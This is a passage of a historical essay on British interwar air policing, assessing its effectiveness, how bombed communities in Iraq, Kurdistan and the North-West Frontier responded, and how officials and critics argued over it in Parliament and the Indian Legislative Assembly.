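Historians have argued over how much ground troops contributed to the outcome of a confrontation with Turkey, which still claimed the Mosul region. The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Bombing to Win* (1996), counts the confrontation as a success for coercion from the air. As Corum summarises Pape's account, Turkish troops made incursions into Kurdistan and massed near the border. The RAF moved squadrons forward, carried out a few raids and made clear that it would attack any large force that crossed. The Turks withdrew in October 1924.

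Corum agrees that the aircraft mattered, but says the army also had two brigade-sized forces north of Mosul at the time, with a total of six battalions and two artillery batteries. He takes these details from a 1925 article by Salmond, who had also sent columns against the Turks in the spring of 1923, so some of the details may belong to that earlier campaign. His main point, that ground troops were there too, holds anyway, because the command's own report, held by the Qatar Digital Library, lists the units of a "Frontier Force" in September 1924.

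Neither account shows whether the Turkish commanders feared the bombers or the ground troops more. Britain had also referred the dispute to the League of Nations in August 1924, so Turkey had diplomatic reasons to avoid a border war. The threat of bombing probably helped move a regular army, but Pape's example can't show that it would have been enough without the troops.

### Palestine and the Faqir of Ipi

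Air control failed most plainly in Palestine. When rioting broke out in 1929, the government had to rush in troops, because aircraft could do little about disorder in the towns. A much larger Arab revolt began in 1936 with about 5,000 insurgents and grew to 15,000 by 1938. That year, 1,138 rebels, 486 Arab civilians, 292 Jews and 69 British people died.

Arthur Harris, who by then commanded the RAF in Palestine, wanted to drop a large bomb on "each village that speaks out of turn". The army refused and used aircraft for jobs such as protecting convoys, so the RAF never tried Harris's method there. Corum thinks the RAF would soon have flattened the wrong village, and the outside world would have heard about it. He also thinks the revolt ended through a compromise that limited Jewish immigration, not through military force.

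The quiet years in Waziristan ended in 1936, when a religious leader known as the Faqir of Ipi raised a revolt. Britain eventually had about 60,000 troops there. More than 650 tribesmen and about 160 of the government's soldiers died in 1936 and 1937. By this time air and ground planners on the Frontier worked side by side from the same map, and Roe thinks the two services got their best results when they cooperated closely. The British still didn't catch the Faqir, and in 1949, two years after they had left, Pakistan's air force was bombing his followers at a camp in Afghanistan.

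### Keeping Faisal in power

Air policing was most successful at keeping a friendly government in office. In Iraq, Britain held the mandate until independence in 1932, and King Faisal reigned until his death in 1933. Leo Amery, the Colonial Secretary, said in 1925 that if the king's authority extended throughout his kingdom, it was "entirely due to British aeroplanes", and that the whole structure would fall to pieces without them. Sluglett, who is very critical of the bombing, thinks this was true throughout the mandate and probably for some years afterwards. According to Hall, the Colonial Office called air control in Iraq "a conspicuous success".

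Even General Haldane, who had doubted in 1920 that aircraft could succeed alone, partly changed his mind. In June 1921 he told Churchill that with enough aircraft he might have stopped the revolt from spreading beyond Rumaitha.

Amery's "entirely" overstates the role of aircraft, since soldiers did much of the fighting in Kurdistan. By 1926 the Iraqi army had six infantry battalions and four cavalry regiments, but this was a small force for a large country, and aircraft let the government punish districts where it had hardly any officials. Amery was also admitting that Faisal's government could not survive without foreign help.

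Sluglett believes the bombing helped to keep it that way, because it became "a substitute for administration". An official who faced a defiant district could find out who had taken its water, whether its sheikh really controlled his tribe and what people could afford to pay. That took patience, and asking for aircraft was much quicker. Sluglett says officials chose aircraft in several cases during the mandate. At Samawah in 1923, the government bombed tribes whose grievances its own intelligence officers had already reported.

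People who paid taxes under threat got little in return. Glubb wrote that he had very rarely heard an official take credit for improving farming or public health in his district. A government that can get obedience without providing anything has less reason to train officials, settle disputes over land and water, or listen to people outside the capital.

But the state's weakness predated the bombers. These tribes had almost managed to avoid taxes and conscription under the Ottomans, who had no aircraft to use against them. A new government with little money might have ruled them just as badly without the RAF, or sent soldiers to burn their villages instead. Aircraft also helped with ordinary administration by flying officials, doctors and mail to remote districts. Sluglett's evidence that officials bombed when they could have investigated is strong, but it is harder to know how much better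 they would have governed without bombing.

The Iraqi government continued to depend on the RAF after British rule ended. Under a 1930 treaty, the RAF was in theory to stop helping it keep order once the mandate ended, but British aircraft stayed in the country. In 1935 tribes on the Euphrates rose up over long-standing land grievances that politicians in Baghdad had exploited. The Iraqi army urgently asked the RAF to intervene, and the RAF prepared aircraft. Kinahan Cornwallis, who was just leaving his post at the Interior Ministry, thought the revolt had nearly spread much further. He believed it stayed within two small districts partly because tribesmen saw British aircraft on reconnaissance, accidentally shot some down, and concluded that Britain was on the government's side.

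Sluglett argues that the RAF propped up whichever politicians were in office, and that only violence could remove them. British aircraft had helped protect ministers from rebellious tribes, but offered much less protection from the Iraqi army, which overthrew the government in October 1936.

### Acquiescence and consent

It is hard to tell what people who had been bombed thought of the government afterwards, because most of the testimony comes from British officials with a service or a policy to defend. Roe says that the tribes made peace after Pink's War with practically no ill will, and that Mahsud leaders were fairly friendly throughout the negotiations. Plumer told the Lords that bombing villages caused bitter hatred that would last for many years, even where it did not show. Lloyd said that Arabs had written to him saying the same about the raids in Ibn Saud's territory.

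British actions are better evidence than what the British told each other. In 1930 they banned the bombing of villages because they thought such bombing would help Mahmud, thereby admitting that it made enemies. That same year, seven years after the operation at Samawah, fear of bombing still restrained the tribes there, which shows lasting deterrence but not consent.

Bombing also failed to bring lasting order to the hinterland of Aden. Declassified UK reports that British aircraft attacked people there or in Yemen in every decade from the 1920s until Britain left in 1967. Mawby (2000) found that the later campaigns often succeeded in the short term but weakened British influence in the long run.

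Ground troops might not have won people over either. Lloyd told the Lords in 1930 that the army's old punitive expeditions had left "a legacy of hate" in Waziristan, but that people there now welcomed soldiers everywhere. The soldiers had brought roads, wages and sports days, and their officers went fishing and picnicking with recent enemies. Yet six years later the Faqir of Ipi found thousands of men in Waziristan willing to fight the soldiers.

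## How the people who were bombed responded

People in the bombed areas paid fines, hid in caves and shot back, and in India a politician took up their case. Most accounts of what they did come from the British officers and officials who were trying to control them. The main exceptions come from a few survivors whom filmmakers interviewed about seventy years later, and from a doctor from the North-West Frontier who described the bombing of 1935 while it was going on.

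The people who were bombed had few ways to leave a record. Corum points out that villagers whom the RAF hit by mistake had no way to complain to Parliament. According to Satia, officials in Iraq severely restricted travel and censored press reports. Many tribesmen could not write. More recent tragedies may also have displaced folk memories of the RAF, as Airminded's blogger suggested in the comments under *Air control in pictures* (2006) when asking a reader whether his Kurdish wife knew of any.

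### Submission

Corum says that once Iraqi tribes understood that the British would bomb people who didn't pay their taxes, tax compliance reached "a satisfactory level", by the government's standards. Sluglett quotes RAF intelligence officers who came closer to the taxpayers' view. Before the Samawah operation of 1923, one tribe there told Moore, the local officer, that in the old days people had shared water fairly and a man could feel "reasonably safe in his house". In April 1924, a few months after the bombing, another officer wrote that many tribesmen thought they were merely paying the wages of "some tomato-eating Effendis in Baghdad" (educated officials). We know of these remarks through British officers, who had little reason to invent them because they were awkward for the government the officers served.

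Some people fled. In 1924 Lord Thomson, who had just left office as air minister, described how aircraft and armoured cars had repelled Wahhabi raiders who invaded Transjordan from central Arabia. The World Socialist Movement's *Where Mussolini Learned Brutality* reprints a *Times* report of his talk. He said the British had killed about 700 of the raiders and the rest had run into the desert in panic, where hundreds more "must have perished from thirst", which suggests that nobody had checked.

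British officials often said that people submitted to bombing because they were fatalistic. Satia quotes the High Commissioner in Iraq, who said in 1932 that people there regarded bombing "almost as an act of God". T. E. Lawrence said that Arabs saw it as "a misfortune from heaven". One commander observed that sheikhs did not seem to resent it when bombs accidentally killed women and children. But a sheikh talking to a British officer knew that the officer could send the aircraft back, so he had good reason to hide his resentment.

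A Kurdish survivor in the documentary *Birds of Death*, which Cambridge Clarion transcribes, was evidently religious, but he also ran for cover when the aircraft came to Kaniya Khoran. He tried to get up the hill to hide, and kept going after a bomb hit the ground near him and shattered his chest. He thanked God for letting him survive.

### Caves, camouflage and night marches

The first raids could be small. A reader of the blog Airminded quotes a Kurdish witness from the book *Kurdistan: In the Shadow of History*, who remembered three aircraft dropping one bomb each, "the size of a roll of hard sugar". Later raids were heavier. Another Kurd told the makers of *Birds of Death* that there were sometimes three raids in a day, and that people hid in caves until the aircraft left.

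The evidence for what the fighters did is British. An army officer who took part in the campaign against Sheikh Mahmud, cited by Corum, reported that the Kurds had learned to camouflage their camps and positions and to move by night, so aircraft often failed to find them. Army officers tended to belittle the air force, but his account is believable because the RAF's own report on the desert raids of 1927–28 describes raiders scattering as soon as they saw or heard an aircraft.

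The airmen adapted with delayed-action bombs and night raids. Hiding also protected people much better than property. A family in a cave could survive a raid and still lose its roof, its winter stores and the ploughing season. The inverted blockade was meant to cause these losses, so a village that had learned to avoid deaths could still have to give in.

According to MERIP, supporters of bombing defended it by arguing that native peoples could adjust their lives to air attack. But the survivors who spoke to the filmmakers had adjusted by leaving their homes, and they described children and old people dying of hunger and cold.

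### Staying put and shooting back

Some of the Mohmands refused to leave their houses during the bombing in August 1935. Dr Khan Sahib, a doctor who represented the North-West Frontier Province in India's central legislature, explained why in the *Legislative Assembly Debates* (1935). He said that everything they owned was in or around the house, and that not everyone had even a mud hut to go to elsewhere. They would "rather like to be buried in" their houses "than leave them", and he said that the bombing did not frighten them.

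He was speaking for the tribesmen as a politician, and he may have made them sound braver than they felt. But his account of where their property was and how few places they had to go is practical and easy to believe. It also casts doubt on the inverted blockade, which relied on people leaving when told to.

Others fired at the aircraft. *Kurdistan and the Kurds*, a British account in the Qatar Digital Library, reports that a reconnaissance aeroplane met heavy rifle fire near Piradi in 1919, during Sheikh Mahmud's first rising. It also reports that several Kurdish tribes, including the Jaff, offered to help the British. Rifle fire occasionally brought down an aircraft, as it probably did in Waziristan in 1925. Khan Sahib complained that by 1935 the bombers over the Mohmand country flew too high for an ordinary rifle to reach.

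Raids did not always break up an armed force. On 11 May 1930 the RAF attacked the Haji of Turangzai, the religious leader on the Mohmand border. According to Hansard (1930), it had to attack again within three days because his son had a force in the field.

### The vote in the Indian Assembly

The people who were bombed had the most difficulty protesting through politics. The Mohmands whom the RAF bombed lived outside the territory that British India administered and had no elected representatives. Indian politicians took up their cause in the Legislative Assembly, the mostly elected lower house of the central legislature, but its votes could not bind the government.

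In August 1933, Muslim legislators objected to the bombing across the frontier, and the Viceroy agreed to address the legislature about it, according to the Manawatu Times' *Frontier Bombing by Royal Air Force* (1933). Papers Past's *Air Bombing of Tribes On Indian Frontier* reports that when he spoke on 30 August, he denied that the bombing was inhumane. He said it had killed nobody and injured one man, and that it worked through the economic loss people suffered when they lost their houses and their daily life was disturbed.

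On 4 September 1935 Khan Sahib moved the adjournment of the Indian Legislative Assembly, forcing a vote to censure the government over the bombing of women and children in villages across the border. The RAF had been bombing in and around the Gandab valley since 19 August, and he said that for the people there "the first warning they get is the first bomb". The previous November, the Secretary of State for India had assured the Commons that warnings were "invariably given", normally 48 hours ahead and never less than 24, by leaflet and where possible by messenger (Hansard, 1934).

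G. R. F. Tottenham, who answered for the military, said that aircraft had dropped notices on 17 August, two days before the first bombs. Khan Sahib had seen no notice in the Peshawar press until 22 August, but leaflets could have fallen on the villages well before any newspaper printed them, and he admitted that he did not know about the earlier warning. He argued more convincingly that a warning was little use to the Mohmands, because they were "absolutely illiterate" and had no vehicles, so they had to carry their belongings away on their backs. Tottenham had already told him that the government also gave the warnings by word of mouth, which would have helped people who couldn't read, but two days was still a short time to empty a house on foot.

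Neither Khan Sahib nor Tottenham knew how many people had died. Khan Sahib insisted that the bombs had killed women and children. He described a bomb that fell on a caravan and another that killed one of the government's own informers, whose life, he said, was worth only eight annas (half a rupee). On 26 August a bomb had landed in mud near his own land and done no damage. Tottenham had no official information about casualties but conceded that there might have been a few. Major Nawab Ahmad Nawaz Khan, a government nominee to the Assembly from the same province, said that no women or children had died as far as he knew. He preferred bombing to sending troops because he thought it cheaper and less deadly for both sides.

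Other members attacked the principle. Bhagavan Das asked why it was necessary to bomb a village after everyone had left. Tottenham answered that a bomb or two nearby might just warn the inhabitants that it was still unsafe to return. K. L. Gauba asked whether a week's notice would have justified bombing London. Tottenham had said that he would condemn the bombing of civilians if it were happening, but that it was not. Bhulabhai Desai, who led the opposition, challenged this denial by asking to whom the government had given notice.

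The Assembly passed the motion by 67 votes to 44. Hindu and Muslim members both voted for it, and government officials voted against. Members had little hope that it would stop the bombing. Gauba predicted that it would join a "long list of Government defeats", and Desai said he wanted to register an opinion whether or not it had any effect. In Britain, the *Manchester Guardian* reported the vote in October, and the World Socialist Movement compared the bombing on the Frontier with Italy's bombing of what it called "defenceless native villages".

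Khan Sahib also tried to explain the tribesmen's grievances besides the bombing. They resented a road the government had built into the Gandab valley and suspected it would be extended. They also objected to British interference in quarrels between tribes. He blamed corrupt interpreters, who he said stirred up trouble because they made money from it. A government member objected that he was straying from the motion, and Khan Sahib soon ran out of time. J. G. Acheson, the Indian government's foreign secretary, answered that the local tribes had asked for the road as protection against raids and had largely built it themselves. He also said the raiders were sheltering murderers.

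### Where fear faded and where it lasted

Months of bombing had not cowed Sulaymaniyah, and Frontier tribesmen had learned from experience to worry little about aircraft that came without troops. But in 1930, seven years after the raids on Samawah, the Special Service Officer at Diwaniyah reported that fear still restrained the tribes there and that the punishment "will always be remembered in the Samawa qadha", or district. Sluglett, a critic of air control, accepts that the deterrent effect "had struck deep".

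The number of deaths may explain part of the contrast. The bombing at Samawah killed 144 people, while the official count for the whole of Pink's War, probably too low, was eleven killed and wounded. The terrain mattered too. Kurds and Frontier tribesmen had mountains and caves, and some could cross a border, whereas the people around Samawah lived on an open river plain. If this is right, people got used to bombing they could survive, but stayed afraid where they had seen it kill many of their neighbours. That would weaken the RAF's later claim that it could get lasting obedience with hardly any deaths. But this explanation rests on very few cases, and the officer at Diwaniyah was praising his own service's bombing.

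Even there the fear had limits. In 1935 tribes rose around Rumaitha, only about fifteen miles from Samawah. Kinahan Cornwallis believed that British aircraft had helped to contain the rising by showing which side Britain was on. Sluglett notes that this belief came from some of the sheikhs concerned, so it is closer than most official opinions to what the tribes themselves thought. Rebels who hoped that Britain would stay out of the quarrel would have found the aircraft discouraging even if they were not much afraid of bombs.

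### Whether bombing bred lasting hostility

Many British officials at the time thought that bombing was turning people against Britain, or would. Plumer and Lloyd warned the House of Lords of lasting hatred. According to Corum, the Viceroy and other senior officials in India feared that bombing would increase the border tribes' hatred of the British, and Field Marshal Milne, the head of the army, argued that constant bombing would never prepare Aden for peaceful administration. Milne had a motive to criticise bombing, because the army was competing with the RAF for money. The officials in India are better witnesses, because they were criticising a method their own government used.

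In 1932 the Auckland Star claimed that by limiting the bombing of Kurdish villages during Mahmud's last revolt, the government had "avoided the bitterness and distress" that heavier bombing might have caused. The newspaper was praising the campaign and reported no Kurdish opinion. But even admirers of air power now assumed that bombing villages made people bitter.

It is harder to show that this bitterness caused later revolts. Acheson listed the government's conflicts with the Mohmands for the Indian Legislative Assembly: expeditions in 1898 and 1908, more fighting during the First World War, and armed raids in 1927, 1930, 1932, 1933 and 1935. The trouble clearly became more frequent after the RAF's two-day success in 1927, as one would expect if bombing made enemies. But Acheson was arguing for punishment, so he had reason to count every recent raid, and the road had given both sides something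 new to fight over. Similarly, the tribes of Rumaitha rebelled in 1935, but the revolt of 1920 had also begun there, two years before the RAF took command in Iraq.

Bombing surely made people angry, and a good deal of evidence shows that it failed to reconcile them to the government. But they already had grievances over taxes, water, land and roads, and nobody has managed to determine how much of their anger was due to the bombing.

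### The revolution of 1958

Satia argues that anger at civilian deaths and at constant foreign surveillance provoked repeated insurgency and made Iraqis distrust their own governments. In her account, air control produced an "entirely justified paranoia about Western dominance" that led to the revolution of July 1958, when army officers overthrew the monarchy Britain had installed.

The best-supported part of this argument concerns the monarchy's dependence on Britain. The RAF kept bases in Iraq until the revolution, and Britain reoccupied the country during the Second World War. Sluglett likewise thinks that the aircraft gave Iraqi politicians an authority that only violence could remove. Because the government owed its survival to foreign bombers, it was bound to look foreign.

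The connection between the bombing itself and the revolution is much weaker. The revolution came in 1958, thirty-five years after the bombing of Samawah, and the men who seized power were officers in Baghdad, not tribesmen from the villages the RAF had bombed. They had more recent reasons to resent the monarchy, including its 1955 alliance with Britain and Britain's attack on Egypt the following year. British air bases probably helped to discredit the monarchy, but Satia asserts a connection to the bombing without tracing it through those years or showing that memories of the bombing motivated the officers.

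She also argues that these memories still shape how Iraqis and Pakistanis see American drones. She told the BBC that the 1920s "still come up a lot" in Iraq, and that Shia clerics will say "This is just like 1920 again". But 1920 was the year of the great revolt against British occupation, before air control began, so the clerics may have been remembering the uprising more than the bombers. In her essay, Satia quotes the owner of an internet café in Mosul who distrusted the American drones still flying over Iraq in 2012. He said he had heard of drones killing "half a village in Pakistan and Afghanistan", recent news that was enough to frighten him without any memory of the RAF.

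People in Sulaymaniyah, which the RAF attacked repeatedly, are more likely to remember the bombing itself. The Elcano Royal Institute's *In Sulaymaniyah every drone recalls a century of betrayal* connects the drones there with the raids of 1923 and 1924, but the betrayal it describes is mainly diplomatic. The 1920 Treaty of Sèvres raised the possibility of a Kurdish state, and the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne dropped it.

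## How officials defended the bombing and how critics answered

British officials also had to defend air policing at home, where the usual objection was that it killed women and children. The fullest public argument, recorded in Hansard, took place in the House of Lords on 9 April 1930, in the debate where Trenchard compared tribal warfare to betting. Trenchard, who had recently retired after ten years as head of the RAF, wanted the government to consider giving it more territory to police. The Earl of Cavan, who had led the army from 1922 to 1926, opposed him, as did Field Marshal Plumer and Lord Lloyd. Lord Thomson, air minister again in the second Labour government, replied to them.

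### Fewer deaths than an army column

Trenchard complained that for twelve years people had called the bomber an inhuman weapon. He asked the peers to compare it with a column of troops, which was likely to fight repeated small actions along its supply line and sometimes had to burn villages. "Does the Air Force do any worse?" he asked. He thought aircraft inherently killed fewer people than troops did, and cited the Mohmands' losses, which were much smaller in 1927 than in 1908.

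This defence depended on casualty figures that the government mostly didn't have. Thomson had evidently decided that casualties were low before anyone had compiled the figures, since he promised the House a paper showing how few there had been.

The claim that bombing saved lives also depended on what Britain would have done without aircraft. If it would have sent a column of troops that killed more people, the claim was right, and none of the critics had a good answer to that. But Britain had refused for eight years to send troops against the Imam of Yemen, and at Samawah in 1923 its own intelligence officer had suggested talking to the sheikhs. In cases like these the alternative to bombing was no attack at all, so all the deaths from bombing count against it.

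Thomson had made a harsher version of the argument in his 1924 lecture about the 700 or so Wahhabi raiders whom British forces killed in Transjordan. According to the *Times* report reprinted in World Socialist Movement's *How Labour Ruled Mespot*, he said that without such "swift and terrible" punishment, restoring order would have taken longer and more people would have died. This may be true of an invading force, which would have gone on killing people if nobody had stopped it, but it is much less convincing for a village that owed taxes, where nobody was dying before the aircraft came.

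Bombing saved British lives. In a memorandum of November 1921, quoted by Satia, the Air Staff pointed out that the attackers at least were safer in air operations. But soldiers in a column shared the danger with the people they were punishing, while bombing left nearly all of it to the people on the ground, a change that a count of total deaths does not show. Satia says that many military thinkers after the First World War nevertheless wanted to reduce total deaths, not civilian deaths in particular, because they saw modern soldiers as civilians in uniform. That reasoning suits the conscript armies of the Western Front better than the RAF, whose airmen had volunteered.

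### Killing the wrong people

Cavan accepted that bombing could inflict casualties on an enemy, but objected that "those casualties may be inflicted on the wrong people". He argued that bombing was bound to be indiscriminate and that "women and children must take their chance". He wanted the powers to discuss limits on bombing, as they had for poison gas and were then doing for battleships and submarines.

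Lloyd added that a rebellion in Africa often depended on a single leader and collapsed without him. Troops could go after that man, he said, but "there can be no selection from the air". Earl Stanhope, who had served in the war, told the peers that dropping a bomb into a fifty-foot circle was like holding a pellet of bird-shot at shoulder height and trying to drop it into a pencil holder on the floor.

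Trenchard replied that bombing was as accurate as gunfire and that airmen were as careful as soldiers. He had been out at night with troops and had found it very hard to tell men from women when attacking villages, especially in countries where "some women wear trousers and some men skirts". This is a fair point against anyone who thought that soldiers killed only fighters, but it is an odd way to defend bombing because it implies that the army also killed women by mistake.

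Officials had conceded Cavan's point ten years earlier. In a 1920 letter in the Qatar Digital Library, the Army Council complained of "promiscuous" bombing in Mesopotamia that could not be relied on to punish only the guilty. In a draft government statement from the same file, officials admitted that no instructions could guarantee that bombs and machine-guns would hit only crowds on which troops would have been justified in firing. The draft would still have allowed armed aircraft in emergencies, when a murderous mob had cut communications and nothing else could stop the mob. It described scouting, carrying messages, dropping propaganda and "moral effect" as the normal uses of aircraft during unrest in "normally peaceful countries".

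The defence scholar Philip Towle gave two examples of such mistakes in a lecture to the Royal Air Force Historical Society (1990) that was otherwise sympathetic to air policing. During the Amritsar riots of 1919, three aircraft went out to deal with the rioters. Two turned back because the crews couldn't tell rioters from other townspeople. The third pilot thought he could, but his bomb hit people going about their normal business. In Iraq, a crew looking for rebels saw two groups of horsemen riding towards each other and dropped a few bombs to scatter them. About a week later the crew learned they had bombed a friendly sheikh's wedding.

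Thomson did not try to show that bombs could hit only the guilty. He told Cavan he was surprised that a man who had seen so much war should think anyone could humanise it. War would always be "a brutal and a bloody thing", he said, and trying to make it gentlemanly might only prolong it. Yet a few minutes later he called the aeroplane "the most humane of weapons" for dealing with these countries. He reconciled the two statements by saying that aircraft deterred people and did not always have to punish them.

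### Whether the threat was usually enough

Trenchard believed that no bombs had fallen in 90 per cent of cases. This was important to the defence because, if the threat alone usually worked, it mattered much less whom the bombs would have hit. Thomson couldn't confirm the figure for Iraq, though he offered to have the information prepared. He told the House instead that an air vice-marshal setting out for the Middle East had said he would feel he had failed "if I drop a single bomb on human beings".

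William Leach, Thomson's deputy in 1924, had given the Labour government's lower figure, that warnings had settled five disputes in six. Speaking in Bradford that September, he added that the RAF had used bombs five times, "without taking a single life". If both figures were right, there had been about thirty disputes. "I am still a Pacifist," he told his local Labour Party, in the report reprinted in The Irish News' *Bombing in Iraq*. "I have slaughtered nobody. I have caused nobody to be slaughtered."

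The World Socialist Movement, which despised the Labour Party, contrasted Leach's denial of any deaths with Thomson's figure of 700 dead raiders and accused Leach of suppressing the facts. The claims don't quite contradict each other, because Leach was speaking of Iraq and the raiders died in Transjordan. But they died in August 1924, while he was a minister in the department that sent the aircraft, so he could hardly say that he had caused nobody to be slaughtered. Even by his own account, the RAF had got its way by destroying property and cattle when warnings failed.

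Even if Trenchard's 90 per cent was right, it would show how often the RAF bombed, not how many people died. Nine peaceful surrenders and one attack like Samawah would fit his figure and leave 144 people dead. The peaceful surrenders also depended on the bombing, because people gave in to a circling aeroplane when they knew what aeroplanes had done elsewhere. Chamier had relied on this effect when he argued for being brutal at the start. Anyone who credits the RAF for the later threats must therefore also hold it responsible for the earlier killing.

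Trenchard also assumed that the government was entitled to what it demanded. He compared an aeroplane to a man with a revolver in each hand facing an unarmed man, who would submit without a fight. He meant this to show that overwhelming force prevents bloodshed, and it often does, but a robber can get a wallet without bloodshed in the same way. Whether such a threat is humane depends partly on the demand, which might be for the return of stolen camels or for taxes that people cannot pay.

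### What a warning excused

Officals also argued that people who received a warning could leave. MPs began asking about warnings soon after the RAF took command in Iraq. In November 1922, Joseph Kenworthy asked in a parliamentary question whether villages were warned before a raid so that women and children could reach safety (Hansard, 1922).

In 1924, warnings became more important to the official defence of the bombing. That year James Thomas, Labour's Colonial Secretary, wrote to the High Commissioner in Iraq that heavy casualties "will not be easily explained or defended in Parliament by me", in a letter quoted by Corum. Such worries help explain why the later drafts of the RAF's *Notes* emphasised warnings more.

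This defence worked only if the warning reached the right village and its inhabitants understood it and had somewhere to go. The RAF did not always give a warning, and Khan Sahib told the Indian Legislative Assembly that warnings were of little use to people who couldn't read and had no transport. Air Chief Marshal David Lee, who chaired Towle's lecture, recalled once flying to a village that turned out to be twelve miles north of where his map showed it, and the leaflets had gone to the wrong place.

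Warning villagers in time reduced deaths, which was a good reason to do it. But officials also used warnings to shift responsibility, arguing that villagers who stayed had chosen the risk. The old and the sick were least able to leave. And a warning excuses the government only if it had the right to order people out of their homes, which depends on whether its demands were just.

### Blockades, shells and spears

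At the end of the debate, Trenchard said he had "never been able to understand" why Britain could starve women and children by blockade but could not use aircraft. Most of his listeners would have thought of the naval blockade of Germany during the First World War. He had also asked them to imagine London's Olympia exhibition hall full of people. He said a bomb would cause horrible casualties there, but a shell would cause worse ones.

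The Air Staff had for years compared bombing with sieges, blockades and army expeditions, largely to defend the RAF's independence. In a 1921 memorandum, it declared that "all war is not only brutal but indiscriminate in its brutality" and listed the harm that civilians suffered from shelling, blockade and invading armies. A 1924 memorandum was titled *Psychological Effects of Air Bombardment on Semi-Civilised Peoples*. The journalist Barry Renfrew attributes to it the claim that "it was not immoral to bomb black women and children". Newton, reviewing Renfrew's book *Wings of Empire*, says that the phrase does not appear in the original.

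Comparing bombing to the blockade of Germany was a good answer to critics who accepted the blockade and thought bombing uniquely wicked, but a poor one to those who disliked both. When Thomson reminded Stanhope that guns had shelled Paris, Stanhope replied, "I admit it is brutal, and that is why I object to reprisals altogether." He wasn't entirely consistent, because he had just recommended naval guns over bombers for any reprisals Britain did carry out.

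As Satia points out, the blockade and the shelling were acts of war, whereas air control was a way of policing a country in peacetime. Britain held its mandate for Iraq on the understanding that it was helping its people towards self-government, and it had made no such claim about the Germans. Thomson himself said in a lecture on Iraq that things had happened there which before the world war "would have been undoubtedly acts of war".

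Air policing meant bombing houses and grain stores until their owners gave in, which would have broken even the rules that lawyers were drafting for war. *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, by the former air commodore Peter Gray, describes a commission that met at The Hague in the winter of 1922–23, with British delegates taking part. Its members unanimously adopted draft rules against bombing to terrorise civilians or to destroy private property of no military character. Britain was among the governments most opposed to the rules, and none ratified them, so they were never binding. They would also have applied only to wars.

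Trenchard also answered the complaint that bombing people who couldn't hit back was unsporting. He said that if both sides had to have equal weapons, the British should have put down their rifles and guns and "used spears" at Omdurman, where they shot down a huge Sudanese army in 1898. He argued that a commander owed it to his own men to win with as little fighting as possible.

Trenchard was right that a government need not give its enemies a sporting chance, but none of his opponents in the debate had asked for one. Cavan was worried about women and children, who would have been no safer if the men had owned anti-aircraft guns. Omdurman is also no precedent for bombing people at home, because the Sudanese there were an army attacking another army.

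### Whether there were any civilians

Some officials defended the bombing with claims about the people being bombed, many of which Satia has collected. Arnold Wilson, who had run the civil administration in Iraq, told the Air Ministry that Iraqis expected harsh justice, cared little about the distinction between fighters and non-fighters, and regarded air action as "legitimate and proper". John Glubb wrote that the Bedouin found war a "romantic excitement" and accepted widows and orphans as natural and inevitable. T. E. Lawrence said that Arabs thought women and children "negligible" casualties compared with "really important men", though he admitted that this was "too oriental a mood for us to feel very clearly".

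Lawrence had sounded different in 1920, when he attacked British policy in Mesopotamia. *Advancing Deterrence and Eradicating Agency*, a student essay on the Iraqi revolt, cites his bitter remark in the *Observer* that bombing houses was a "patchy way" of getting the women and children.

In 1932, while a disarmament conference was discussing limits on bombing, the High Commissioner in Iraq argued that "civilian population" meant something different there than in Europe. The tribes were heavily armed, he said, so all their men were potential fighters. This was partly true, since most tribesmen had rifles and the tribes had no separate army. But the argument didn't apply to women and children, and it didn't justify bombing men who were not yet fighting. Britain had conscripted millions of its own men in the First World War, so by the same reasoning every healthy man in London was a potential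 fighter too. No British official would have agreed that a foreign air force could therefore bomb London in peacetime.

Officials didn't consistently believe that Iraqis accepted the bombing, either. Laming Worthington-Evans, who succeeded Churchill as war secretary in 1921, wrote mockingly that he doubted Britain would win the acquiescence of "the fathers and husbands of Mesopotamia" if Arabs realised that peaceful control depended on "our intention of bombing women and children". By 1930 the authorities in Kurdistan were worried enough about resentment to stop the bombing of villages there.

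These claims belonged to an older habit of ranking peoples. Gray cites an 1898 lecture at a British military institute in which W. V. Herbert said a code of ethics in war could apply only between equally civilised nations, not between the English and the Zulus. The RAF's 1922 operations manual had a chapter on war against "an Uncivilised Enemy" and called such enemies "savages". Gray warns against judging this language by modern standards of equality, since it was ordinary at the time.

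That is fair about the language, but many people at the time condemned the bombing, and they did not have to believe in equality to do so. Lloyd spoke in the Lords of "Oriental and semi-civilised races" and was proud of the British gift for getting on with them. He opposed bombing because he thought it would squander that gift. People could rank races without approving of bombing them, though the ranking made arguments like the High Commissioner's much easier to accept. The claims about acceptance and potential fighters depend on such beliefs, unlike the comparisons with columns and blockades. British officials would have thought those claims absurd if anyone had made them about people in Kent.

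### Intimidation in place of government

Plumer and Lloyd thought air policing would be wrong for the empire even if it killed very few people. Plumer accepted bombing to stop raids and attacks across a frontier, but he called it "a mischievous power" when used against a civil population. He also thought British rule depended on daily contact between soldiers and inhabitants, which taught the inhabitants that the British stood for justice and humanity. Aircraft could only visit, and the "passive acquiescence" they produced was not enough for a government that wanted people to be contented and "actively loyal".

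Lloyd put it more strongly, saying that Trenchard's proposals would replace the administrator, who mixed freely with people and set an example, with "an impersonal and inhuman agency". Its only weapons in peacetime, he said, would be intimidation and punishment.

Lord Gorell, a former junior air minister, thought this criticism unfair to Trenchard, who had not proposed to abolish administrators. Gorell understood him to mean only that when punishment was necessary, aircraft might carry it out more cheaply and humanely than troops. Gorell described the speech accurately, but he did not address what Sluglett later found in Iraq, that officials who could call for aircraft had less reason to do the slow work of administration.

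Thomson agreed that contact was valuable but thought infantry too expensive a way to get it. He said that police work demoralised soldiers. He also thought it bad politics to get people in a mandated territory used to the presence of armed forces when the aim was to prepare them to defend themselves. But bombers are armed forces too, and Iraq's government was still relying on them years later, which weakens this last point. When Lloyd objected to terrorising the Frontier, Thomson answered that the political authorities in India had asked for aircraft in 1927 and that he presumed "they knew their business".

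Plumer and Lloyd had a rosy view of what soldiers did among the people they ruled, and the revolt in Waziristan six years later does not support it. But their objection did not depend on a death toll, so it would have stood even if all of Trenchard's figures had been right.

### The army's own record

Most of these critics had ties to the army, which was losing money and territory to the RAF. Worthington-Evans was the minister responsible for the army, Cavan was a general and Plumer was a field marshal. Towle says the army's "usual argument" was about the bombing of women and children, and explains that the army found it harder to keep its share of the defence budget as the RAF took over more territory.

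Corum thinks the army's humanitarian argument "falls flat" because its own expeditions routinely burned crops and food stores and fired artillery into villages. He also says that most army officers in the colonies heartily approved of prompt action by the RAF. But Lloyd admitted that the old expeditions had left hatred behind, and he was defending the newer policy of roads, wages and resident officers instead.

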